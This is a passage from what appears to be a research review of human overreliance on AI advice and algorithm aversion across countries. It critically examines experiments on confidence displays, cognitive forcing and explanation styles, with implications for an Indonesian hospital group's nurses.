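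The experiments in Pakistan, Turkey and China all tested what people do when an AI gives them wrong advice. They provide little evidence about another form of automation bias, which is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. A nurse who waits for an alarm before checking on a patient runs this risk. Sánchez describes a British study in which ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

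Sánchez also searched four databases for research from Latin America, in English, Spanish and Portuguese, in July and August 2026, and found no eligible study of how doctors there reason with AI. The search did not cover theses, conference papers or journals outside the databases, so such studies may exist.

### Nine countries, one curve

The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Three were in East Asia (China, Japan and South Korea), and the others were Australia, Britain, France, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or fully obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look. After giving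 an initial answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst in an average of eight out of nine rounds, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

In the 2023 preprint, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. This figure covers right and wrong suggestions from both humans and AI, so it is not a rate of automation bias. It also includes rounds where the suggestion matched the person's first answer. With two possible answers and suggestions that are right half the time, a suggestion will contradict the first answer in half of the rounds, however good the person is at the task. If people switched only when contradicted, they switched in about 46% of those rounds.

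The study's main result is that people with a moderate *AI background* were the most likely to switch when the suggestion came from an AI. AI background is a score that combines familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with no background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

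The fall to 16% is less solid than it looks. The prediction comes from this equation, which also includes terms for age, education and so on:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

Here p is the chance of switching and B is the background score, from 0 to 1. If p is 20% when B is 0, the equation predicts that p peaks at 25% when B is about 0.42 and falls to 16% when B is 1. But nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the equation gives 19%, and three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31. Across the range of scores in the sample, the predicted chance rises by about 5 points and then falls back to about 20%.

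Less switching doesn't necessarily show better judgment either, because half of the AI's suggestions were right. A better sign of calibration is that, among people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of relevant switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But participants weren't assigned their AI background, so something else about those who had more of it may explain the improvement.

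Horowitz and Kahn's equation has only one pair of coefficients for background, so it assumes that the curve has the same shape in all nine countries (on the scale of the equation). It also includes *country fixed effects*, which give each country its own starting level of switching. If Japanese participants switched less than Americans at every level of background, the fixed effects would absorb that difference. But if moving from no background to a middling score raised switching by 10 points in Sweden and by nothing in China, an analysis of those two countries with equal samples would find a rise of about 5 points, which would be wrong for both.

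Researchers would have to let the coefficients differ between countries to test that assumption. The preprint doesn't report effects by country, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds in China or Japan, or even how often people there followed wrong advice. An average over nine countries can show automation bias even if it is absent in one of them.

Some countries may count more than others in the curve. The equation uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI suggestions because it leaves out rounds without answers about political ideology (missing for 22% of all rounds) or attitudes to AI (missing for 18%). If people in Russia or China were more reluctant to state their politics than people in Sweden, the curve describes them less well.

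The samples from China and Russia also covered only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had published a national AI strategy, and mostly ones that ranked high for AI investment and research. None of the countries is low-income or in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The study gives the Indonesian hospital group a reason to record how much its nurses know about AI, but the group can't use it to predict how they will behave.

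For comparing countries, the older experiments by Chien, Lewis and colleagues with American, Taiwanese and Turkish participants are a better model.

### Professionals and panel members

Differences in profession can easily look like differences in nationality in these comparisons. The American evidence comes mostly from online panels, while the experiments in Pakistan and Turkey tested doctors. The little evidence available suggests that panel members, despite having seen many trick questions, are less suspicious of AI advice than professionals are.

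*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used MTurk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. The survey suggests that MTurk workers hurry to finish as many tasks as possible. That is plausible, but the European radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and they followed wrong advice most of the time.

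*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared Prolific members with tutors on a tutoring task. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, Prolific members answered wrongly 75.5% of the time and tutors 66.0%. The study counts all of these errors as overreliance, including any that people would have made without the AI, so part of the gap may come from the tutors' greater skill.

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey, and found the cadets less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. They suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but concede that they can't prove it. Nationality could account for some of the difference, since the cadets all attended an American academy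 and the public sample came from nine countries. So could two more years of exposure to chatbots, since the cadets took part about two years after the preprint on the public's results appeared.

The hospital group would face the same difficulty if it tested its nurses and compared them with the American panel. American nurses would be a much better comparison group.

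## Check preferences between human and algorithmic advice

The hospital group's nurses could also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Rejecting advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion. Two well-known papers, both with largely American samples, seem to conflict on whether people are averse to algorithms.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory used data from MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Before the main task, participants saw the errors in their own forecasts, in a statistical model's forecasts, in both or in neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine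 their bonus.

The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own errors were almost as confident in themselves as people who had seen no forecasts.

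The published tests allow a rough comparison of the effect's size across studies. The measure φ is the correlation between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model:

φ = √(χ² ÷ number of people)

Here χ² is the test statistic in the paper.

| Participants | Task | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | MBA students, own forecasts or the model's | 0.38 |
| Laboratory | MBA students, another person's forecasts or the model's | 0.23 |
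| MTurk | Airline passengers, own forecasts or the model's | 0.12 |
| MTurk, larger repeat | Airline passengers, own forecasts or the model's | 0.15 |

The effect was weaker on MTurk, but the MTurk participants also did a different task, in which the model's lead was much larger. The weaker effect could be due to the sample or the task.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to show the opposite. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and let them guess again. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it came from the algorithm and 30% when it came from other people. They also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38%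 against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

People can prefer algorithmic advice and still rely on it too little. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, but people who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. Those who thought it came from other people also relied on it too little.

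### How both findings can hold

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the earlier studies, people who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it to human judgment or were about evenly split. People may therefore start out with a fairly positive view of an algorithm and lose confidence in it once they see it make mistakes.

People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may just be attachment to one's own opinion.

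Not everyone in the American samples appreciated algorithms, either. Logg and colleagues gave four estimating and forecasting tasks to 301 MTurk workers and 70 national security professionals. The MTurk workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice, whereas the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the MTurk workers' when the advice came from an algorithm. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men). But nurses also have professional judgment to defend, so the professionals may be a better guide than the MTurk workers to how nurses would react.

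*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) lists several reasons people refuse an algorithm's advice, including a wish to stay in control, a moral or emotional objection to being judged by a machine, and a belief that human experts have knowledge that an algorithm lacks. A record of the algorithm's accuracy might persuade someone who doubts its ability, but it doesn't address a wish to stay in control.

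In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) tried to separate beliefs about ability from dislike of algorithms themselves. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

### Students in Osaka

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, studied 288 students at Osaka University. Each student looked at a year of a stock's prices, forecast the price 30 days later, saw an algorithm's forecast and then made a final forecast. Half had a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and half had a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%. The researchers told them these figures at the start.

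Some students also did ten practice forecasts. Afterwards they saw either their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's. When students could adjust their forecasts freely, they moved this share of the distance towards the algorithm:

| Practice | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Saw their own errors | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Saw their own and the algorithm's errors | 0.48 | 0.17 |

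Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway towards those of either algorithm. They knew how inaccurate the algorithm was but not how inaccurate they were. After practice, they knew that their own average error was about 8%, so they could work out that the bad algorithm was less accurate than they were. They relied on it much less, but still too much. In a version of the task where students had to choose between their own forecast and the bad algorithm's, the average error of those who had seen only their own errors rose from 6.6% to 7.8%.

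The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether the students preferred algorithms to people. It also tested students in only one country, so it can't show that Japanese students overrely more than Americans.

The Osaka study allows a partial check on the finding about errors. In the American studies, people who had seen the model's errors were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. In Osaka, students who had seen the good algorithm's errors relied on it slightly more than students who had seen only their own, but the difference was within chance. The contrast with the American results could reflect a difference between populations, but the Osaka students already knew the algorithm's average error, so its mistakes can't have surprised them much. Dietvorst and colleagues had told people only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model.

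### India and the United States

*Is Algorithm Aversion WEIRD?* (Liu, Kirshner and Lim, 2023) compared India and the United States in two online studies using medical and financial scenarios. Overall aversion did not differ between the countries, but the reasons for it did. Believing that algorithms neglect a person's unique characteristics increased aversion more among Americans than among Indians. Familiarity with algorithms also affected aversion differently in the two countries.

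An invented example shows how the totals can match. Suppose aversion is the number of points by which people rate a human adviser above an algorithm, and worry about uniqueness runs from 0 to 4:

aversion in the United States = 0.4 + (0.4 × worry)

aversion in India = 1.0 + (0.1 × worry)

If the average worry is 2 in both countries, the average aversion is 1.2 points in both. Suppose a company redesigns its medical app to show how each recommendation depends on the patient's own history, and this lowers worry by one point in both countries. Aversion falls to 0.8 in the United States but only to 1.1 in India. The two countries started with the same level of aversion, but the redesign has a smaller effect in India because the mechanism differs.

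The example assumes that worry about uniqueness causes aversion to algorithms. If people who already dislike algorithms mention uniqueness because it sounds like a good reason, the redesign may have no effect in either country. An experiment that changed the worry would be much better evidence than a correlation.

Participants were also responding to hypothetical scenarios. Someone who imagines receiving a diagnosis has no symptoms and loses nothing by preferring the doctor. In the drone experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, ratings did not match behaviour, so groups that report equal aversion in a questionnaire could still behave differently.

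### A survey in 20 countries

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos et al., 2025) covered many more countries, including Indonesia, India, Nigeria and Japan. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to trust and recommend algorithms in 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as setting priorities for medical care. Participants never had to choose between an algorithm and a human adviser, so the study measured trust in algorithms, not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

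The researchers designed the study to test the effects of explanations, stakes and statistical literacy rather than to compare countries. They recruited 3,260 people through social media and analyzed the 1,921 who gave complete answers, an average of 96 per country, with a mean age of 26.

Their main result is that the relationship between statistical literacy and trust depends on the stakes. In scenarios that included a sentence about how the algorithm worked, their model predicts that people who answered every statistics question correctly would trust the algorithm about 0.6 points more at low stakes, and about 0.6 points less at high stakes, than people who answered none correctly. But the model, like Horowitz and Kahn's, assumes that this pattern is the same in every country, so the study can't show whether statistical literacy relates to trust the same way in Indonesia as in the United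 States.

The country estimates are also easy to misread. The researchers compared every country with Armenia, probably because it comes first in the alphabet. Trust was significantly lower in Japan (by 0.24 points), the United Kingdom (0.16) and the United States (0.12), but not in Indonesia (0.09). The American and Indonesian estimates are only 0.03 points apart on a five-point scale, so the difference in significance doesn't show that Americans trust algorithms less than Indonesians do.

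### History, religion and exposure

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, offer three explanations for why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do, two of which are historical and religious. In the historical explanation, they argue that early societies in both regions probably held animist beliefs, in which spirits inhabit the natural world, but that Western thought moved towards treating humans as separate and superior. The religious explanation is that Shinto and Buddhism kept a place for non-human spirits, while Christianity ranked humans above animals and objects. A robot would therefore seem less alien in Japan, and less of a threat to what makes people special.

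Both explanations predict that trust should be high in Japan. In the 20-country survey it was the lowest, even after the researchers adjusted for familiarity with algorithms, data and AI. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the Japanese participants were a convenience sample and the scenarios involved software rather than robots. The evidence from India doesn't support the explanations either. Liu and colleagues found no overall difference from the United States, and the Indian participants in the drone experiment were the ones who rated the human as more capable than the AI.

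None of these studies measured whether participants held animist beliefs, so they test the prediction but not the reason behind it. India is also an imperfect test, since most of the Asian evidence that Yam and colleagues cite comes from China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The explanations are even less useful to the hospital group, because most Indonesians are Muslim and an argument based on Shinto and Buddhism gives no clear prediction for them.

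The third explanation is exposure to robots, through the media and direct experience. Japanese children grow up with friendly robots such as Doraemon, while Western films often show machines turning on people. Asia also has more robots per worker, and some studies have found that people who have encountered a robot feel less negative about robots in general.

This explanation has better support. In the survey by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, each extra point of self-rated familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with 0.55 points more trust, while the highest and lowest countries were only 0.40 points apart. However, people who like algorithms may use them more, so the trust could have come first. The low Japanese estimate is not evidence against an effect of exposure, because the model had already removed any difference that familiarity explained.

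Exposure can also make people less accepting of algorithms. In the American studies, seeing a model's errors made people less willing to use it. A nurse who has spent a year correcting a bad transcription program may likewise trust it less. Familiarity also worked differently in India and the United States. Yam and colleagues accept that people may learn about a machine's failures as well as its strengths, and they cite studies in which Japanese participants were about as wary of robots as Americans or Europeans. They also say that most of their proposed mechanisms remain untested. It is therefore too simple to assume that more exposure will bring more acceptance in a new country.

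Other explanations don't depend on a division between East and West. Howell suggests that people in countries with weak institutions may prefer an algorithm's precision to inconsistent or corrupt human decisions. If so, their trust in AI depends as much on the officials they deal with as on the technology.

Dong, Conway and colleagues studied 500 people in each of 20 countries. They predicted how reactions to AI would vary between countries based on the psychological traits people think an occupation requires and how far they think AI could have those traits. The prediction held for six occupations, including doctors and judges. The hospital group could ask its own nurses the same questions, and would probably learn more from their answers than from Indonesia's religious history.

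### What a designer can infer from matching totals

If patients in India and the United States say they are equally reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, a company launching the same product in both countries can reasonably plan for similar resistance, provided that people act roughly as they answered.

The company can't assume that the same remedy will work in both countries. If Americans object mainly because they feel the algorithm ignores their circumstances, a more personal recommendation might win them over. Indian patients might care more about whether a doctor has approved the advice. The company should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their overall preference. Since stated reasons can be wrong, it should also test each remedy in each country.

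The company also cannot assume that the totals will stay equal. Experience with the product, or the first widely reported error, may raise acceptance in one country and lower it in the other. A comparison made before launch would miss these changes, so the company would need to measure again once people have used the system and seen it fail.

Patients in two countries can also be equally reluctant to follow an algorithm but differ in how well they tell right advice from wrong. A design that makes people more willing to follow the algorithm would help in a country where most of the advice patients reject is right, but could do harm in one where most of it is wrong.

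## Check the interventions meant to calibrate trust

A good calibration intervention makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice more often. Much of the evidence for the best-known interventions comes from American or English-speaking members of online panels. Researchers who ran experiments elsewhere usually changed the task or the intervention as well as the population, so few of these experiments show whether the original effect carries over.

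### Judging first, or slowing down

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgments. The theory is that people rarely examine each piece of AI advice and instead decide whether to follow it based on their general impression of how good the system is. Making them think about the case itself should make them more likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

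Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 MTurk workers living in the United States. Of the 191 who gave their education, 177 had or were pursuing a college degree or a doctorate. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it or had to click a button to see it, depending on the design.

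These are the results for picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| Design | Followed the AI | Right answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Forcing | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | – |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, give or take about 8, and the three versions did not differ measurably. But people with no AI still did far better on these questions.

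Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can estimate how they did on the rest:

accuracy when the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong) ÷ 0.75

This gives about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing also seems to have made people reject some correct advice, though less often than wrong advice. That is worthwhile only where following a bad suggestion does more harm than ignoring a good one.

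Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the effect of forcing varied with *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) by 9 points among high scorers and 3 points among low scorers. The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so it could be chance. For picking the ingredient alone, the gains were closer, at 21 and 17 points.

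Even if the difference is real, it may not matter much for the hospital group. If half the panel and a quarter of the nurses scored high, reweighting would lower the expected gain from 6 points to 4.5.

Experiments in Spanish had less encouraging results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 Spaniards on Prolific judged three criminal cases from witness testimony. A supposed AI rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest saw the rating first. Everyone had to confirm or change the AI's rating.

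In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. Of the people who judged the case before seeing that rating, 66.2% were right at first, but only 43.2% chose the right answer when they then had to confirm or change the AI's rating. Among people who saw the AI's rating first, 34.2% chose the right answer. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final answers could be due to chance.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings, and 260 native Spanish speakers, of whom 40% were Mexican, 37.7% Spanish and 8.5% Chilean. Of those who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases when they confirmed or changed the wrong ratings, compared with 29.5% of the others.

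It would be easy to conclude that judging first works for Americans but not for Spanish speakers. The numbers don't support that, because few participants in the Spanish experiments accepted the wrong ratings to begin with:

| Experiment | Followed wrong advice without forcing | With forcing | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| Spain | 19.7% | 13.5% | 31% |
| Spanish speakers, several countries (at least once in three cases) | 24.2% | 21.1% | 13% |

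The effects look fairly similar when measured as a ratio. The Spanish samples are too small to distinguish a 25% fall from no fall.

The AI's wrong rating still did harm. In the third case of the first experiment, more than 40% of each group neither followed the AI nor answered correctly, so they must have chosen the only other option, a medium probability of guilt. The AI mostly made people unsure rather than persuading them, and judging the case before seeing the AI's rating didn't prevent this.

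Researchers could also use the second Spanish experiment to compare countries. The paper reports results for all nationalities together, but the data are public. Each group had only about 52 Mexicans, so analyzing them separately would reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

Interventions may have more overreliance to correct in real use. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Those officials disagree with the system in only 3.2% of cases. Such high agreement doesn't prove overreliance, but it is very different from what the Prolific members did.

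Hospital staff may also dislike cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and a nurse who checks 60 results in a shift would spend half an hour on 30-second waits. The MTurk workers had to sit through the delay to get paid, but a nurse might find a way around it or stop using the system.

### Showing the AI's confidence as a number

A confidence display puts a figure, such as "80% confident", beside each piece of advice. If the AI is right about 80% of the time when it shows that figure, users can follow the advice with high figures and check the rest.

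Research on these interventions usually starts from an experiment, published in 2020, in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared showing an AI's confidence with hiding it. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that showing confidence helps people calibrate their trust.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) points out that a low confidence number makes people doubt the AI even when they are less likely to be right themselves. Suppose the display shows 60%. A specialist who is right in 75% of such cases should usually overrule the AI, while a nurse who is right in 50% of them should usually follow it. If the nurses respond to the number as the specialists do, the display could improve the specialists' decisions and make the nurses' worse.

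The confidence an AI states can also be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 Prolific members whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

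| Average confidence shown | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

(The paper reports the "right" column the other way round, as a "disuse rate" of 73% to 83%. By its definition, that rate includes people who didn't switch because they already had the right answer, so it greatly overstates how often people rejected right advice.)

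Displaying the AI's confidence as 10 points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the error.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI switched to wrong answers less often than those in the first experiment (31.6% against 41.3%), but they also switched to right answers less often (19.6% against 26.8%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not measurably more than the 7.2 points in the first experiment. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its stated confidence.

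The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one because the researchers recruited the groups separately. For example, 36% of the people given the overconfident AI had a master's degree in the second experiment, compared with 12% in the first.

All of Li and colleagues' participants spoke English as their first language. The researchers work in Singapore and the photographs are American, but the paper reports only the participants' gender, age and education, not their nationality, so their country is unknown. The study doesn't show whether people elsewhere would believe a wrong number as readily.

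Confidence figures that are accurate for American patients may be wrong for Indonesian ones. The hospital group can check this part of the problem on its own past cases, without an experiment on nurses. If the AI shows about 80% confidence for 200 of these cases, it should have been right in about 160. If it was right in only 130, or 65%, the display is overconfident for these cases, and results from American studies that used an accurate display won't apply.

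### Expressing confidence in words

Chatbots can express certainty or doubt with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". To test how people respond to these phrases, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 Prolific members hard trivia questions about capital cities and showed them only the beginning of an AI's reply. Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the phrase was confident and about 10% of the time when it was uncertain.

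They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", about 90% of the time. Cautious wording therefore helps only if the AI uses it. When not asked to state their confidence, the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 did so in only about 5% of answers.

Three other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. In the first group, the AI's wording matched its accuracy, and people soon followed it almost perfectly. In the second, five of the AI's confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. People relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the later rounds, when the wording was accurate again, they still made good choices only 86% of the time. The third group saw a similar run of needlessly hesitant answers and made good choices in 98% of the later rounds.

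The researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so these groups may look better at reading the wording than most people would be. All participants were in the United States. Unusually, Zhou and colleagues say in their limitations section that their results give a narrow, American view and that people from other cultures might respond differently.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested part of that concern in a follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual Prolific members for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Each person did a similar trivia task in both languages, with 30 questions in each. Separately, the researchers had language models answer exam questions in five languages, with a phrase expressing confidence in each answer, and counted how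 often the confident answers were wrong.

They multiplied the two rates:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when confident | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
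| Llama 3.1 70B is wrong when confident | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Risk with Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |

Differences in how a model performs and in how readers respond can cancel out. Llama 3.1 70B's confident answers were wrong more often in French than in English, but people relied on them less in French, so the risk was almost the same. Someone who looked only at the model would have expected French speakers to face a greater risk.

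GPT-4o used uncertain phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English, as Japanese speakers themselves tend to do. This may not make the Japanese answers safer, because the same people relied on uncertain phrases more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they took them as ordinary politeness. An American finding that "I think it's" makes people check an answer could therefore fail to hold in Japanese, even with a perfect translation.

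The claim that the risk is highest in Japanese depends on a formula that covers only confident answers and ignores how often the AI gives them. GPT-4o used confident wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. The chance that an answer is confident, wrong and relied on is then about 3.1% in English (0.42 × 7.5), 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese. But these figures leave out wrong answers with uncertain wording, which people also rely on more in Japanese.

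The study has other weaknesses. It used only five confident phrases in each language, so one unusually persuasive Japanese phrase could affect the result. Participants never saw a complete answer. The models are from 2024, so their error rates are out of date, although people's reactions to the wording may change more slowly.

Testing the same people in both languages is still a strong design, because age, education and panel can't explain the gap between a person's English and Japanese answers. But it tests the effect of language rather than nationality. Participants needed advanced language skills, so they may differ from Japanese speakers who seldom use English. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of this part because the models produced too few uncertain phrases in it. Recruiting would also have been difficult, since they had to add a handwriting test to keep out bots when they hired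 people to rate the models' Mandarin phrases.

The hospital group should therefore test the actual Indonesian phrases. A few dozen nurses could read the start of an answer in each wording and choose whether to rely on it or check it. The test wouldn't show whether the wording improves their decisions, but it would reveal any phrase that nobody treats as a warning.

### Explanations and what they refer to

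Explanations are meant to help people calibrate their trust by letting them see when the AI's reasoning is faulty, but people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, every design with an AI included explanations, and participants who saw the AI's suggestion immediately still followed it 64% of the time when it was wrong.

Peters and Carman suspect that the usual kind of explanation, which they call *internalist*, also suits Western users better than others. An internalist explanation refers to what goes on inside the system, such as what it "thinks" or which features it weighed. An *externalist* explanation refers to context, rules, social roles or what happens with other people. In one of their examples, a learning app called Wiski gives the internalist explanation "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this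 exercise!" The externalist version is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

The argument rests on research into how people explain human behaviour. Someone might say that a nurse helped a patient because she is kind or because helping patients is her job. In several studies, Americans favoured the first, internalist kind of explanation, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned roles, norms or circumstances. If people expect machines to explain themselves in the same way, those outside the West may find internalist explanations less satisfying and trust them less.

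The hypothesis may be true, but none of the 206 user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed had tested it, and 183 of them focused on internalist explanations. The hypothesis also concerns preferences. An explanation that Indian users like better could make them trust the AI more when it is wrong as well as when it is right, which would not improve calibration.

Some of the proposed examples would also make poor tests. In one pair, the internalist version states how confident the system is, while the externalist version says the answer "will be correct". Zhou and colleagues found that people treat plain statements as confident ones, so the externalist version might increase reliance in any country. The Wiski pair has a similar problem, because only the second version offers evidence from other users. A fair test would give both versions the same information and degree of confidence, then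 measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately in at least two populations.

Research with community health workers in India has examined the more basic question of whether users understand explanations at all. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed rural workers who had tried a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns. In earlier work summarized in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), such health workers knew little about AI, were fairly open to it and often assumed that it could not be wrong. Misreadings were widespread even with simple visual explanations.

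None of this tests Peters and Carman's hypothesis, because interviews about one prototype can't show whether another kind of explanation would have worked better. But it suggests that the hospital group should first ask a few nurses to say in their own words what an explanation means. If the nurses misread it, choosing between internalist and externalist versions hardly matters yet.

### Cues, feedback and a second opinion

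Another approach is to step in only when someone seems to trust a machine too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a system that does this by monitoring when people rely on the machine and showing them a cue. In an online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable in some weather. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, the cues improved trust and performance.

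Okamura and Yamada work in Tokyo, but their participants may have lived elsewhere. The method may also need adjusting for each population, because a system that has learned to recognize excessive trust from one group's behaviour could misclassify another's. For instance, it could classify a nurse as trusting the AI too much because she often follows it, even though she has no specialist to ask.

The best evidence of a calibration intervention working outside the West comes from a study by Tse and colleagues that had a different main purpose. Students in Osaka made practice forecasts and saw their own errors. Afterward, they relied much less on a bad algorithm and only slightly less on a good one. That is close to ideal calibration, although the students also knew each algorithm's average error. Hospitals can use the same method if they have past cases with known outcomes.

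Trust calibration was less successful in a study of doctors in Japan. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu had physicians at Dokkyo Medical University diagnose 20 cases with help from an AI that takes medical histories. Trust calibration did not significantly improve their accuracy. However, the study was a quasi-experiment, which lacks full random assignment, and its result doesn't rule out a useful improvement. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either, since wrong advice still misled the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

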